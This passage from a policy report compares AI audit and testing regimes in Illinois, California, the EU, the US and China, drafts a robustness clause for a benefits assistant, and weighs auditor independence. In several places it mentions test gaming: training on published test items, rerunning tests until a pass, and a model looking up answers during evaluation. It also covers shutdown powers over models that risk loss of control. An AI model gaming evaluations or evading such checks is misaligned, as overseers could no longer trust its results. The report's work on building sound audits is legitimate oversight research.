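Neither law requires any company to have an audit. Both apply to AI systems as well as models, so, unlike the Illinois act, they could affect the vendor of the benefits assistant if it sold to a Californian agency.

The main incentive to volunteer is that, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but concedes that the exact meaning is unclear. If a claimant sued the vendor over a wrongful refusal and the vendor produced an IVO's report, a court could reasonably want to know whether the IVO measured wrongful refusals at all. If the report contained the 3%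 rate and the vendor had done nothing about it, the claimant's lawyer might use the report as evidence against the vendor.

Companies that expect good results have the most reason to volunteer for an audit, so a voluntary scheme may miss the companies that most need one. It can still build up a supply of competent auditors for a later mandate.

SB 813 also requires the state to reduce duplicate work. An IVO assessment may draw on earlier audits, including those under ISO/IEC 42001, after an analysis of what they leave out. For the benefits assistant, the omissions would include its rate of wrongful refusals.

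The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, sets the deadlines. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. It has until 1 December 2027 for the part of the law that Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies as the auditor registry. Mondaq gives both dates for the registry in different places, but the May date in the order is for the IVO criteria.

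### California's November recommendations

The same order gave the agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, with the help of outside experts. The agency had to consider whether to station IVOs inside the large developers' offices, and whether to have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that these companies already file. An IVO would decide which standards were adequate for this verification.

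The recommendations Newsom announced on 18 November give that role to the state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. IVOs would turn these standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

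This would address both weaknesses of the Illinois audit. If a state standard set the limit at 10 tasks out of 20, a developer could no longer comply by setting a limit of 18 in its own framework. Regulators would also see the full results.

Under the plan, the state would license IVOs and could revoke a licence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the work continues.

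State officials could order a model shut down immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. The state could also limit how far companies use AI to design more powerful AI.

None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an openly supportive account, Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger danger to the plan than Congress. Writing the standards may be just as difficult. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because its standards were late, and a state standard for catastrophic risk would have to set the thresholds that SB 53 left to developers for lack of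 evidence.

### Outside evaluators in the EU code

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they meet these rules.

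Under the code's safety chapter, a developer tests its own model and also has qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

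The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce. It could also make the requirement easy to avoid, because the developer runs the search and offers the terms. An evaluator might turn down a badly paid contract that allows only two weeks for testing, and the developer could then record that it had found nobody.

These evaluators examine a model, whereas an Illinois auditor examines whether a company followed its own rules. The code also covers the company's rules. At least once a year, a developer must itself assess whether its framework is adequate and, separately, whether it has followed that framework. The Illinois act combines these two questions.

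### Federal testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary testing framework (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). A developer submits a model, and federal agencies measure its cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. If the model is capable enough, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

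Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

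That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers, who now know what the government can do to a model it dislikes. But under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant would normally know what it had to prove and how to appeal. This benchmark is classified, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass, or compare one decision with another.

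The administration still presents its approach as cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced a further order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The checks in Amodei's plan would come early enough to change what a company does next, whereas an Illinois auditor arrives once a year and may find a problem months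 after a release.

### Objections

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which can mean that large companies use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. That charge is weak in Illinois, where a start-up below the $500 million threshold needs no audit. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to read his proposal carefully, but it does not show that outside testing is a bad idea.

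Capture can also mean that the rules, or the people applying them, come to favour the companies under scrutiny, and this worry is harder to dismiss. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill after concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. These changes may well have improved the bill, and the delay gives auditors time to build expertise. Still, a developer that must undergo audits helped to define them, and it will also write the framework and choose the auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's results, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract. California's idea of having the state assign auditors addresses this more directly.

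Another objection is cost, since developers in Illinois pay for the audit and share the state's costs of running the scheme. Companies of this size should be able to afford the auditor's bill, and they may worry more about what the auditor writes down. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. For the public, part of an audit's purpose is to produce useful evidence of wrongdoing. But developers could respond by recording less, or by sending sensitive reviews through their lawyers, leaving the auditor less to examine.

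Companies also complain about conflicting state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the state laws "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard, which is currently more accurate than Levi and colleagues' description of them as an emerging patchwork. The three laws share the same computing and revenue thresholds, and a company can handle most of their differences by following the strictest rule. For example, California allows 15 days to report a critical incident and the other two states allow 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies all three.

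That reply will get weaker if California adopts its November recommendations. A developer could then face both a state-assigned verifier applying Californian standards and an auditor it chooses applying the Illinois act. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law if that law also requires independent audits, but it has no such provision for other states' laws. A good federal audit law would solve the problem. The June order does not qualify because it requires neither audits nor incident reports.

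SB 53 and the RAISE Act are missing from the table below because they require no outside check.

| Regime | Object checked | Trigger | Checker | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | A large developer's compliance with Section 10, including its own framework | Every year from 2028 | Auditor the developer hires | The act and the developer's framework | Published report; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
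| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI models and systems, and a company's controls over them | The company's choice | Registered auditor or IVO | State law and the auditor's stated methods | Under SB 813, relevant to liability but not conclusive |
| California, November recommendations (not law) | AI models and their developers | All stages of training, development and deployment | Licensed IVO, perhaps assigned by the state | Baseline standards set by the state | Unredacted findings go to regulators; separate power to order an emergency shutdown |
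| EU code of practice | A model's systemic risks | The developer's risk assessment, unless an exception applies | Independent evaluators the developer appoints | The code's rules for evaluations | Results inform the developer's own decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| US federal framework | A model's cyber abilities | The developer submits a model | Federal agencies | Classified benchmark | Up to 30 days' early access for the government; no formal veto |

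## Writing a test requirement that an auditor can check

Suppose a regulator's rule for benefits software reads "the system shall be tested for robustness". The vendor types ten questions with spelling mistakes into the assistant, gets sensible answers and files a one-page note. That satisfies the rule. An auditor may consider the test worthless but has no grounds for a finding, because the rule doesn't specify what robustness means, how much testing is enough, or what result would be a failure.

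A regulator or standards committee can write a better requirement by starting from the harm. For example, a claimant might lose money because the assistant misread a payslip with an unfamiliar layout. The property to test is then whether the assistant's recommendation stays the same when only the layout changes. Once the committee has defined that property, it can choose a test and a limit. An outline from NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, proposes a similar order for a future standard on AI testing: objectives, then requirements, then test methods. It also notes that some characteristics are testable in theory but not in practice. For those, a committee should ask for other evidence instead of a test.

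### The parts of a clause

An auditor can check a test requirement if the clause settles nine things:

- the property claimed, and what the definition leaves out
- the exact system and version, including the vendor's instructions and database connections as well as the model
- the test procedure, including the settings and the number of times the tester runs each item
- who chooses the test items
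- the sample size
- the scoring rule, including who or what applies it
- the pass threshold
- the evidence to keep
- what triggers a retest

The property being measured needs the most care. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose or run a test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the EU cooperate on AI testing. If the clause defines the property, the vendor cannot pick a convenient definition.

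The guidance also advises evaluators who score answers with software to compare the scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that automation encourages testers to measure whatever software can score easily. In the benefits assistant, software can easily tell whether a draft recommends approval or refusal. The draft's reasons are much harder to score, but a claimant needs them to appeal.

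Thresholds also need a justification. For wrongful refusals, an obvious starting point is caseworkers' error rate without the assistant. If nobody has measured that rate, the committee is guessing and should say so in the standard.

### China's standard, number by number

China has a standard for chatbots and other generative AI services that specifies nearly every number in its test requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The figures here come from a May 2026 English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

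The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of the state, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and content that fails to help the user, apply to specialised services such as medical information.

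For its tests of a model's answers, the developer builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for checking by people, and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers in each check |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
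| Does the model answer questions it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The developer must update all three banks at least once a month.

Without the limit on refusing harmless questions, a model that refused everything would score 100% on the second test and probably pass the first as well. The harmless questions must also cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnicity and health, so that a model can't pass by avoiding these topics altogether.

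Only the 90% figure is in the main text. The 95% and 5% limits are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text instead requires the model to refuse "obviously extreme" questions and answer all the others, a rule that is vaguer and, read literally, stricter.

An auditor could check most of this by counting. But a service can pass and still have serious faults, partly because the 90% is an average over all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but each risk would then need a larger sample.

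The developer also writes the questions. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can make the other 870 easy. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require these questions to differ from the ones in the official test.

The 90% figure also does not cover the filters that stand between the model and the public, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any further processing. Separate provisions cover monitoring of the running service. The developer must repeat its assessment after "important" updates, but the standard does not define "important", so a developer and an auditor could easily disagree about whether a monthly release requires a retest.

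### Who runs the tests in China

The standard supports a filing procedure that generative AI services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must go through before they open to the public. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains the procedure, based on the May 2024 draft. Developers run the tests themselves or hire an agency of their choice, though industry insiders said almost nobody hired one. Developers submit their test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data to the authorities.

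The authorities then get access to the model and run their own tests. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but in practice a model must pass its tests to be approved, and passing them is not enough. The authorities' tests make up for some of the weaknesses of self-testing, but outsiders can't tell how much because they don't know whether those tests resemble the published ones.

Bit Wise concludes that the standard's main purpose is political censorship, which seems right because the standard requires extra questions on political content. A regulator elsewhere can adopt the paired limits on refusals without the list of forbidden subjects.

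### Rules without numbers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names these properties but leaves the other parts of a checkable clause to the unfinished harmonised standards or to the vendor. There is good reason to keep numbers out of the law, because the same article applies to exam-marking software, border checks and the benefits assistant, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them.

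International standards on AI testing mostly cover how testing is done. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. The tester identifies the system's risks, uses them to select tests, and documents the work. The document describes tests of models and data quality, ways to design test cases, and measures of how much of the system the tests cover. Its table of contents lists no clause on pass marks.

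If a regulation required the benefits assistant's vendor to follow ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an auditor could check whether the vendor had a risk assessment, whether each test addressed a risk in it, and whether the records were complete. The auditor would catch the vendor with ten misspelled questions and no plan, but might not catch one that had carefully documented why it considered misspellings the main risk.

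NIST's voluntary guidance is also about process. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose, run and report tests in which software scores a model's answers to a fixed set of tasks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft tells evaluators to state the uncertainty in their scores, to avoid claims that go beyond what they tested, and to consider carefully before giving a model internet access, because the model might look up the answers.

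Smith also notes that such tests work best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less well when a person is part of the process. For the benefits assistant, a test can measure how often the draft is wrong, but not how often the caseworker notices the error.

Comments on NIST's draft AI 800-2 closed in March, and the international network's guidance of July 2026 still builds on that draft. NIST has since published two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment in late November. A regulator could use these drafts to write the procedure in a clause, but would have to find the threshold elsewhere.

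### Fixed numbers or a good process

An auditor can quickly check whether a model refused 285 out of 300 questions, but deciding whether a vendor's risk assessment was reasonable may take weeks of argument with the vendor, who usually knows the system better than the auditor. Numeric requirements also let buyers compare products, and they protect the auditor from pressure because they leave less to negotiate.

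Numerical thresholds go out of date. China's 2024 draft standard called for 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate, and the final text kept both figures a year later. By then, according to Bit Wise, the technology company NetEase was reporting that provincial offices often demanded more, and was advising developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it profits when clients think they need more of them. But if it was right, the published figures had become only a minimum before the standard took effect, and neither developers nor independent auditors could look up what the offices actually required.

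Evaluators call a test "saturated" when the best models all score too highly for it to separate them. Such a test is useless for comparing those models but may be fine for a certificate, since a minimum requirement is meant to be met by every product. Saturation is a problem when products pass because their developers trained them on the questions, and a published test with a fixed pass mark gives every developer a reason to do that.

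Process rules stay relevant for longer. An instruction to identify risks and test for them will still make sense when the assistant reads video evidence or handles a benefit that doesn't exist yet. But a weak test can pass an audit if the paperwork is good, especially if the auditor is inexperienced or wants to keep the client.

Some of the nine parts go out of date faster than others, so a committee does not have to choose one approach for the whole clause. The rules for who chooses the test items, how to score them and what evidence to keep can stay the same for a decade, but the threshold and the items themselves need frequent revision.

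### Keeping a clause current

Keeping test items secret is the most direct way to prevent training on the test. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched AITE, a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have never seen. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Its AI centre has also worked with Scale AI on a private test of 600 chemistry questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without gaining the same ability elsewhere. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is common among evaluators.

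A test can be kept secret and still be irrelevant. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE begins with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and that NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance in other uses.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a well-known customer-service test whose answer key had errors that counted some correct work as wrong. Outsiders could find those errors because the test was public. With a secret test, the vendor should at least be able to see the items it failed and dispute the scoring. The auditor then has to retire the items the vendor has seen.

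Retiring test items is practical if new ones are easy to get. The agency closes new claims every week, so it can supply fresh test files indefinitely, as long as data protection law allows it. China's monthly updates keep the questions in line with current censorship, but they do little to stop the developer from training on the questions, because it writes the new ones too.

A committee can put thresholds in an annex and let a smaller group amend it. This helps only if the group can act without reopening the whole standard. In the EU, the Commission would presumably also have to cite the revised annex in the Official Journal before compliance with it gave a presumption of conformity. A small group that can change thresholds quickly is also an attractive target for lobbying, so it should publish its reasons and the data it used.

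An expiry date forces a committee to review a threshold it might otherwise forget. The clause must also specify what happens if the review is late, which is likely, given that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the AI Act. If the threshold lapses, vendors face no limit. It is safer to keep the old threshold in force as a minimum and require every new certificate to state that the threshold is overdue for review.

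### A robustness clause for the benefits assistant

NIST's draft defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. Princeton University's comment suggests varying three groups of circumstances: the wording of a request, the format of the data, and technical faults such as a database that doesn't respond. In tests of 14 leading models, AI agents often coped well with technical faults but had trouble when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The study ran each task five times because the same agent often gave different results under identical conditions.

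For the benefits assistant, "the system shall be tested for robustness" could become:

1. Property: The rate of wrongful refusals shall stay within the limits in point 7 when the facts of a claim are the same but the file or the working conditions change. This clause does not cover deliberate attacks.
2. System: The vendor shall submit the complete assistant in the version it intends to supply, and record the versions of the language model, instructions, database connections and settings.
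3. Procedure: The auditor shall run each claim in its original form and in four altered forms: with letters reworded, with the fields of forms and payslips in a different order, with poor-quality scans, and with one database lookup failing. The auditor shall run each form five times.
4. Choice of items: The auditor shall draw claims at random from those the agency closed in the past six months. The vendor shall not see them before the test or train on them before the auditor retires them.
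5. Sample size: The auditor shall use at least 1,000 claims, which gives 25,000 drafts.
6. Scoring: Two experienced caseworkers shall decide each claim separately, without seeing the assistant's draft, and a third shall settle disagreements. A draft is a wrongful refusal if it recommends refusing a claim that they would approve.
7. Thresholds: Wrongful refusals shall not exceed 3% of drafts for the original files or 4% for any one of the altered forms. The assistant shall make a recommendation in at least 95% of drafts, except when a lookup fails. These figures are in an annex, and the committee shall review them every two years. They remain in force until it replaces them.
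8. Evidence: The auditor shall keep the files, drafts, scores and version records for as long as the certificate is valid, together with a record of every abandoned or repeated run and a list of claims on which the five runs disagreed.
9. Retest: The vendor shall rerun retired claims before each update. The auditor shall repeat the full test with new claims every year, and before the vendor changes the language model or extends the assistant to another benefit.

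The 3% and 4% are illustrative, and a committee would need data on caseworkers' own errors to justify them. It would also need a statistical calculation to check whether 1,000 claims are enough to tell the two rates apart. Point 6 is probably the most expensive part, because caseworkers have to decide every claim again. The auditor can't use the agency's original decisions as the answer key because some of them were wrong.

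The minimum rate of recommendations in point 7 copies the idea behind China's limit on refusing harmless questions. Without this minimum, the assistant could avoid wrongful refusals by leaving every difficult claim undecided. Point 8 requires a record of abandoned runs so that no one can keep repeating the test until the assistant passes and then report only the last attempt.

Point 7 also sets a separate limit for each altered form, which can determine whether the assistant passes. Suppose the assistant produces 5,000 drafts for each form, with 160 wrongful refusals for reworded letters, 330 for reordered fields, 190 for poor scans and 40 for failed lookups. The rate across all 20,000 drafts is 3.6%, which would pass a single limit of 4%. But the rate for reordered fields is 6.6%, so the assistant fails, and the vendor knows it has to fix how the assistant reads payslips.

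## Choosing auditors who are competent and independent

The robustness clause leaves most of the work to the benefits assistant's auditor. If the rule lists the auditor's duties but doesn't set qualifications, the vendor can hire someone who isn't competent or independent.

An authority therefore has to settle five things before it accepts a report:

- competence: whether the team can do the work, which here takes knowledge of benefit law and statistics as well as language models
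- method: which procedures the auditor follows, and whether another team could repeat them
- independence: which ties to the vendor disqualify an auditor, and which ones it only has to disclose
- liability: who pays if a careless report lets a faulty assistant refuse people money
- supervision: who checks the auditor's work and can stop it from auditing

### What ISO/IEC 42006 covers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses all five, but only for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which supplies most of the rules on independence. A certifier may not work as a consultant on management systems, and anyone on its staff who has advised a company on one must wait two years before auditing that company. The people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. The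 certifier needs insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities, and an accreditation body supervises it, partly by observing its auditors at work.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. Auditors have to understand how organisations develop and use AI systems and how to judge an AI risk assessment, and the certifier has to allow enough days for the audit.

None of these requirements involves testing a model, so a certifier could meet them all without anyone on its staff having run the benefits assistant once. To measure wrongful refusals, the agency would do better to use a testing laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test listed in a laboratory's scope, so the agency should read the scope first. For example, accreditation for network security doesn't show that a laboratory is competent to test language models.

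### The rules in Illinois, California and the EU

The table compares the Illinois act with California's auditor registration law (as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) and with the EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies.

| | Illinois act | California, AB 1405 | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | None | Registration, for anyone who files the required information and pays the fee | Designation by a member state |
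| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | The team must together have the skills the audit needs | Permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | Independence from the provider and its competitors |
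| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned | No consultancy and no part in designing the systems |
| Former staff of the company | No fixed gap, but the report must list conflicts of interest | 12-month gap for those with material responsibility for the subject of the audit | No fixed gap |
| Liability insurance | No specific rule | No specific rule | Required, unless the member state bears the liability |

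The Illinois General Assembly's act covers auditors' qualifications in one sentence. It counts experience "contracting with" experts, so a firm with no such experts on its own staff can qualify. The act also bars a financial interest without defining it. Shares in the developer obviously count, but it is unclear whether a large contract to test the developer's models does, and the first audits could well begin before a court has decided.

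California's rules would disqualify more auditors. A consultancy that designed the vendor's test plan could not audit the results. An engineer who built the assistant's payslip reader and then left the vendor could not audit it for 12 months. A former sales assistant could start at once, unless some other tie, such as shares in the vendor, cast doubt on their judgement. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator can re-examine an audit years later.

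California's rule is weaker for moves in the other direction, from auditor to company. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but may do so the day after it ends. Legislators removed a 12-month ban on such moves from an earlier version of the bill. An auditor who hopes to work at an AI company next year has a reason to write a favorable report, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

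Registration proves little about competence. The applicant lists any certifications it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and files its operating procedure, from which it can redact trade secrets. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards are treated as meeting California's rules on independence and competence, and the state's accountancy board investigates suspected violations. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it could leave the board to decide whether a firm knew enough about language models.

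The voluntary tier for IVOs comes closer to testing competence and method. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies, will help develop the criteria. These engineers know a lot about which methods work, but some of their employers will be the IVOs' clients.

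Notified bodies in the EU must have enough in-house expertise to judge the work of any subcontractor. Neither American state specifically requires this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has lighter conditions for outside evaluators, who need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience testing models, and adequate information security.

### Few organisations have both skills

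James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, describe the shortage of auditors in an opinion piece in The Korea Times. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written set of controls, the form of audit Illinois requires, but have less experience of using expertise on frontier models in that work. Specialist evaluation organisations have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify that a company has complied with a rule.

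The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with the companies they would audit, and that this is the one arrangement the Illinois act forbids. That overstates the act, which forbids financial interests. An unpaid research collaboration may still affect an auditor's judgement, but it does not obviously break the law. The Malackowskis would gain from a larger assurance industry, but their description of the gap is hard to dispute.

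Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, even the benefits assistant needs a sizeable audit team, including someone who understands the database connections and someone who has decided benefit claims. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology that also call for specialists in fields ranging from privacy to mental health.

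The obvious solution is a joint team in which an accounting firm leads and an evaluation organisation runs the tests. This works only if the person who signs the report understands the test results well enough to reject them. Otherwise the accounting firm's familiar name appears on work that nobody there has checked. The EU's requirement for in-house expertise addresses this problem, and American regulators could copy it.

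### Standards written by the evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

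The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. This helps because a single evaluator can leave out an awkward finding without anyone noticing, which is harder when another organisation has seen the same evidence.

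The letter's ban on other significant business goes further than the Illinois act, at least if "financial interest" is read narrowly. An accounting firm that already does a developer's tax work would probably fail the letter's test. Applying the ban strictly would shrink the already small supply of auditors.

Joe Bak-Coleman has repeatedly criticised the forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the forum members' links to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 is also lenient about family and friends,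 and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Some of these links are hard to avoid, since few people learn how frontier models work without working for, or with, the companies that build them. But a donor who owns part of an AI company has a reason to want reassuring findings, even if the donor also fears AI and might otherwise prefer alarming ones. Readers can't judge how much that matters unless they know about the stake. Disclosing it would take little effort, and the forum has no good reason to leave it out.

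California's law would close several of the gaps that Bak-Coleman lists. It covers recent employment in a relevant role and talks about a job during the audit, and its general ban on compromising interests would probably cover shares held by a close relative. Neither AEF-1 nor California's law addresses another of Bak-Coleman's concerns, that an evaluator may hold back for fear that the company will not invite it again.

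### Who hires the auditor and who pays

Evaluators admit to this worry. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR described it to California's senators as a "soft pressure". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they watch their words because they hope the companies will give them access again. These remarks show that evaluators feel the pressure, though they don't prove that anyone has softened a report. A reader of the finished report would have no way to detect the pressure's effect.

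How to pay the auditor is the most important choice in designing an audit scheme because it affects every later judgement the auditor makes. The choice has three parts: who selects the auditor, who pays, and who decides whether to rehire them.

A developer that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more agreeable one the next year. California's SB 813, like the Illinois act, forbids payment that depends on the results, but it doesn't prevent this. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. If a developer had to keep its auditor for three years and could dismiss it only with the state's consent, the auditor would have less reason to fear being replaced until the contract was nearly over.

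In November, California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning the auditor instead. The developer would still pay, but would no longer choose the auditor or decide whether to renew the auditor's contract.

A third option is a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money for evaluators is unpredictable and too small. Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute as well, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. Under the Tech Policy Press plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, would get the fund started. This is practical because the companies have the money, but they should not control the fund's grants. A compulsory levy under a public body would keep them from doing so, and no company could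 threaten to stop contributing. Either kind of fund does little good if each developer still picks its own auditor from a list, because the auditor has to please the developer to get the next job.

Insurers could also pay for audits. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. An insurer loses money if its inspector misses a fault, so it wants accurate inspections, at least for losses it has agreed to cover. This could work for data breaches or failed software, but it is much less promising for disasters that would bankrupt the insurer, or for cases where someone is wrongly denied a small government benefit and never sues.

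### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and placed 233 of them, chosen at random, in a new system for two years:

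- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

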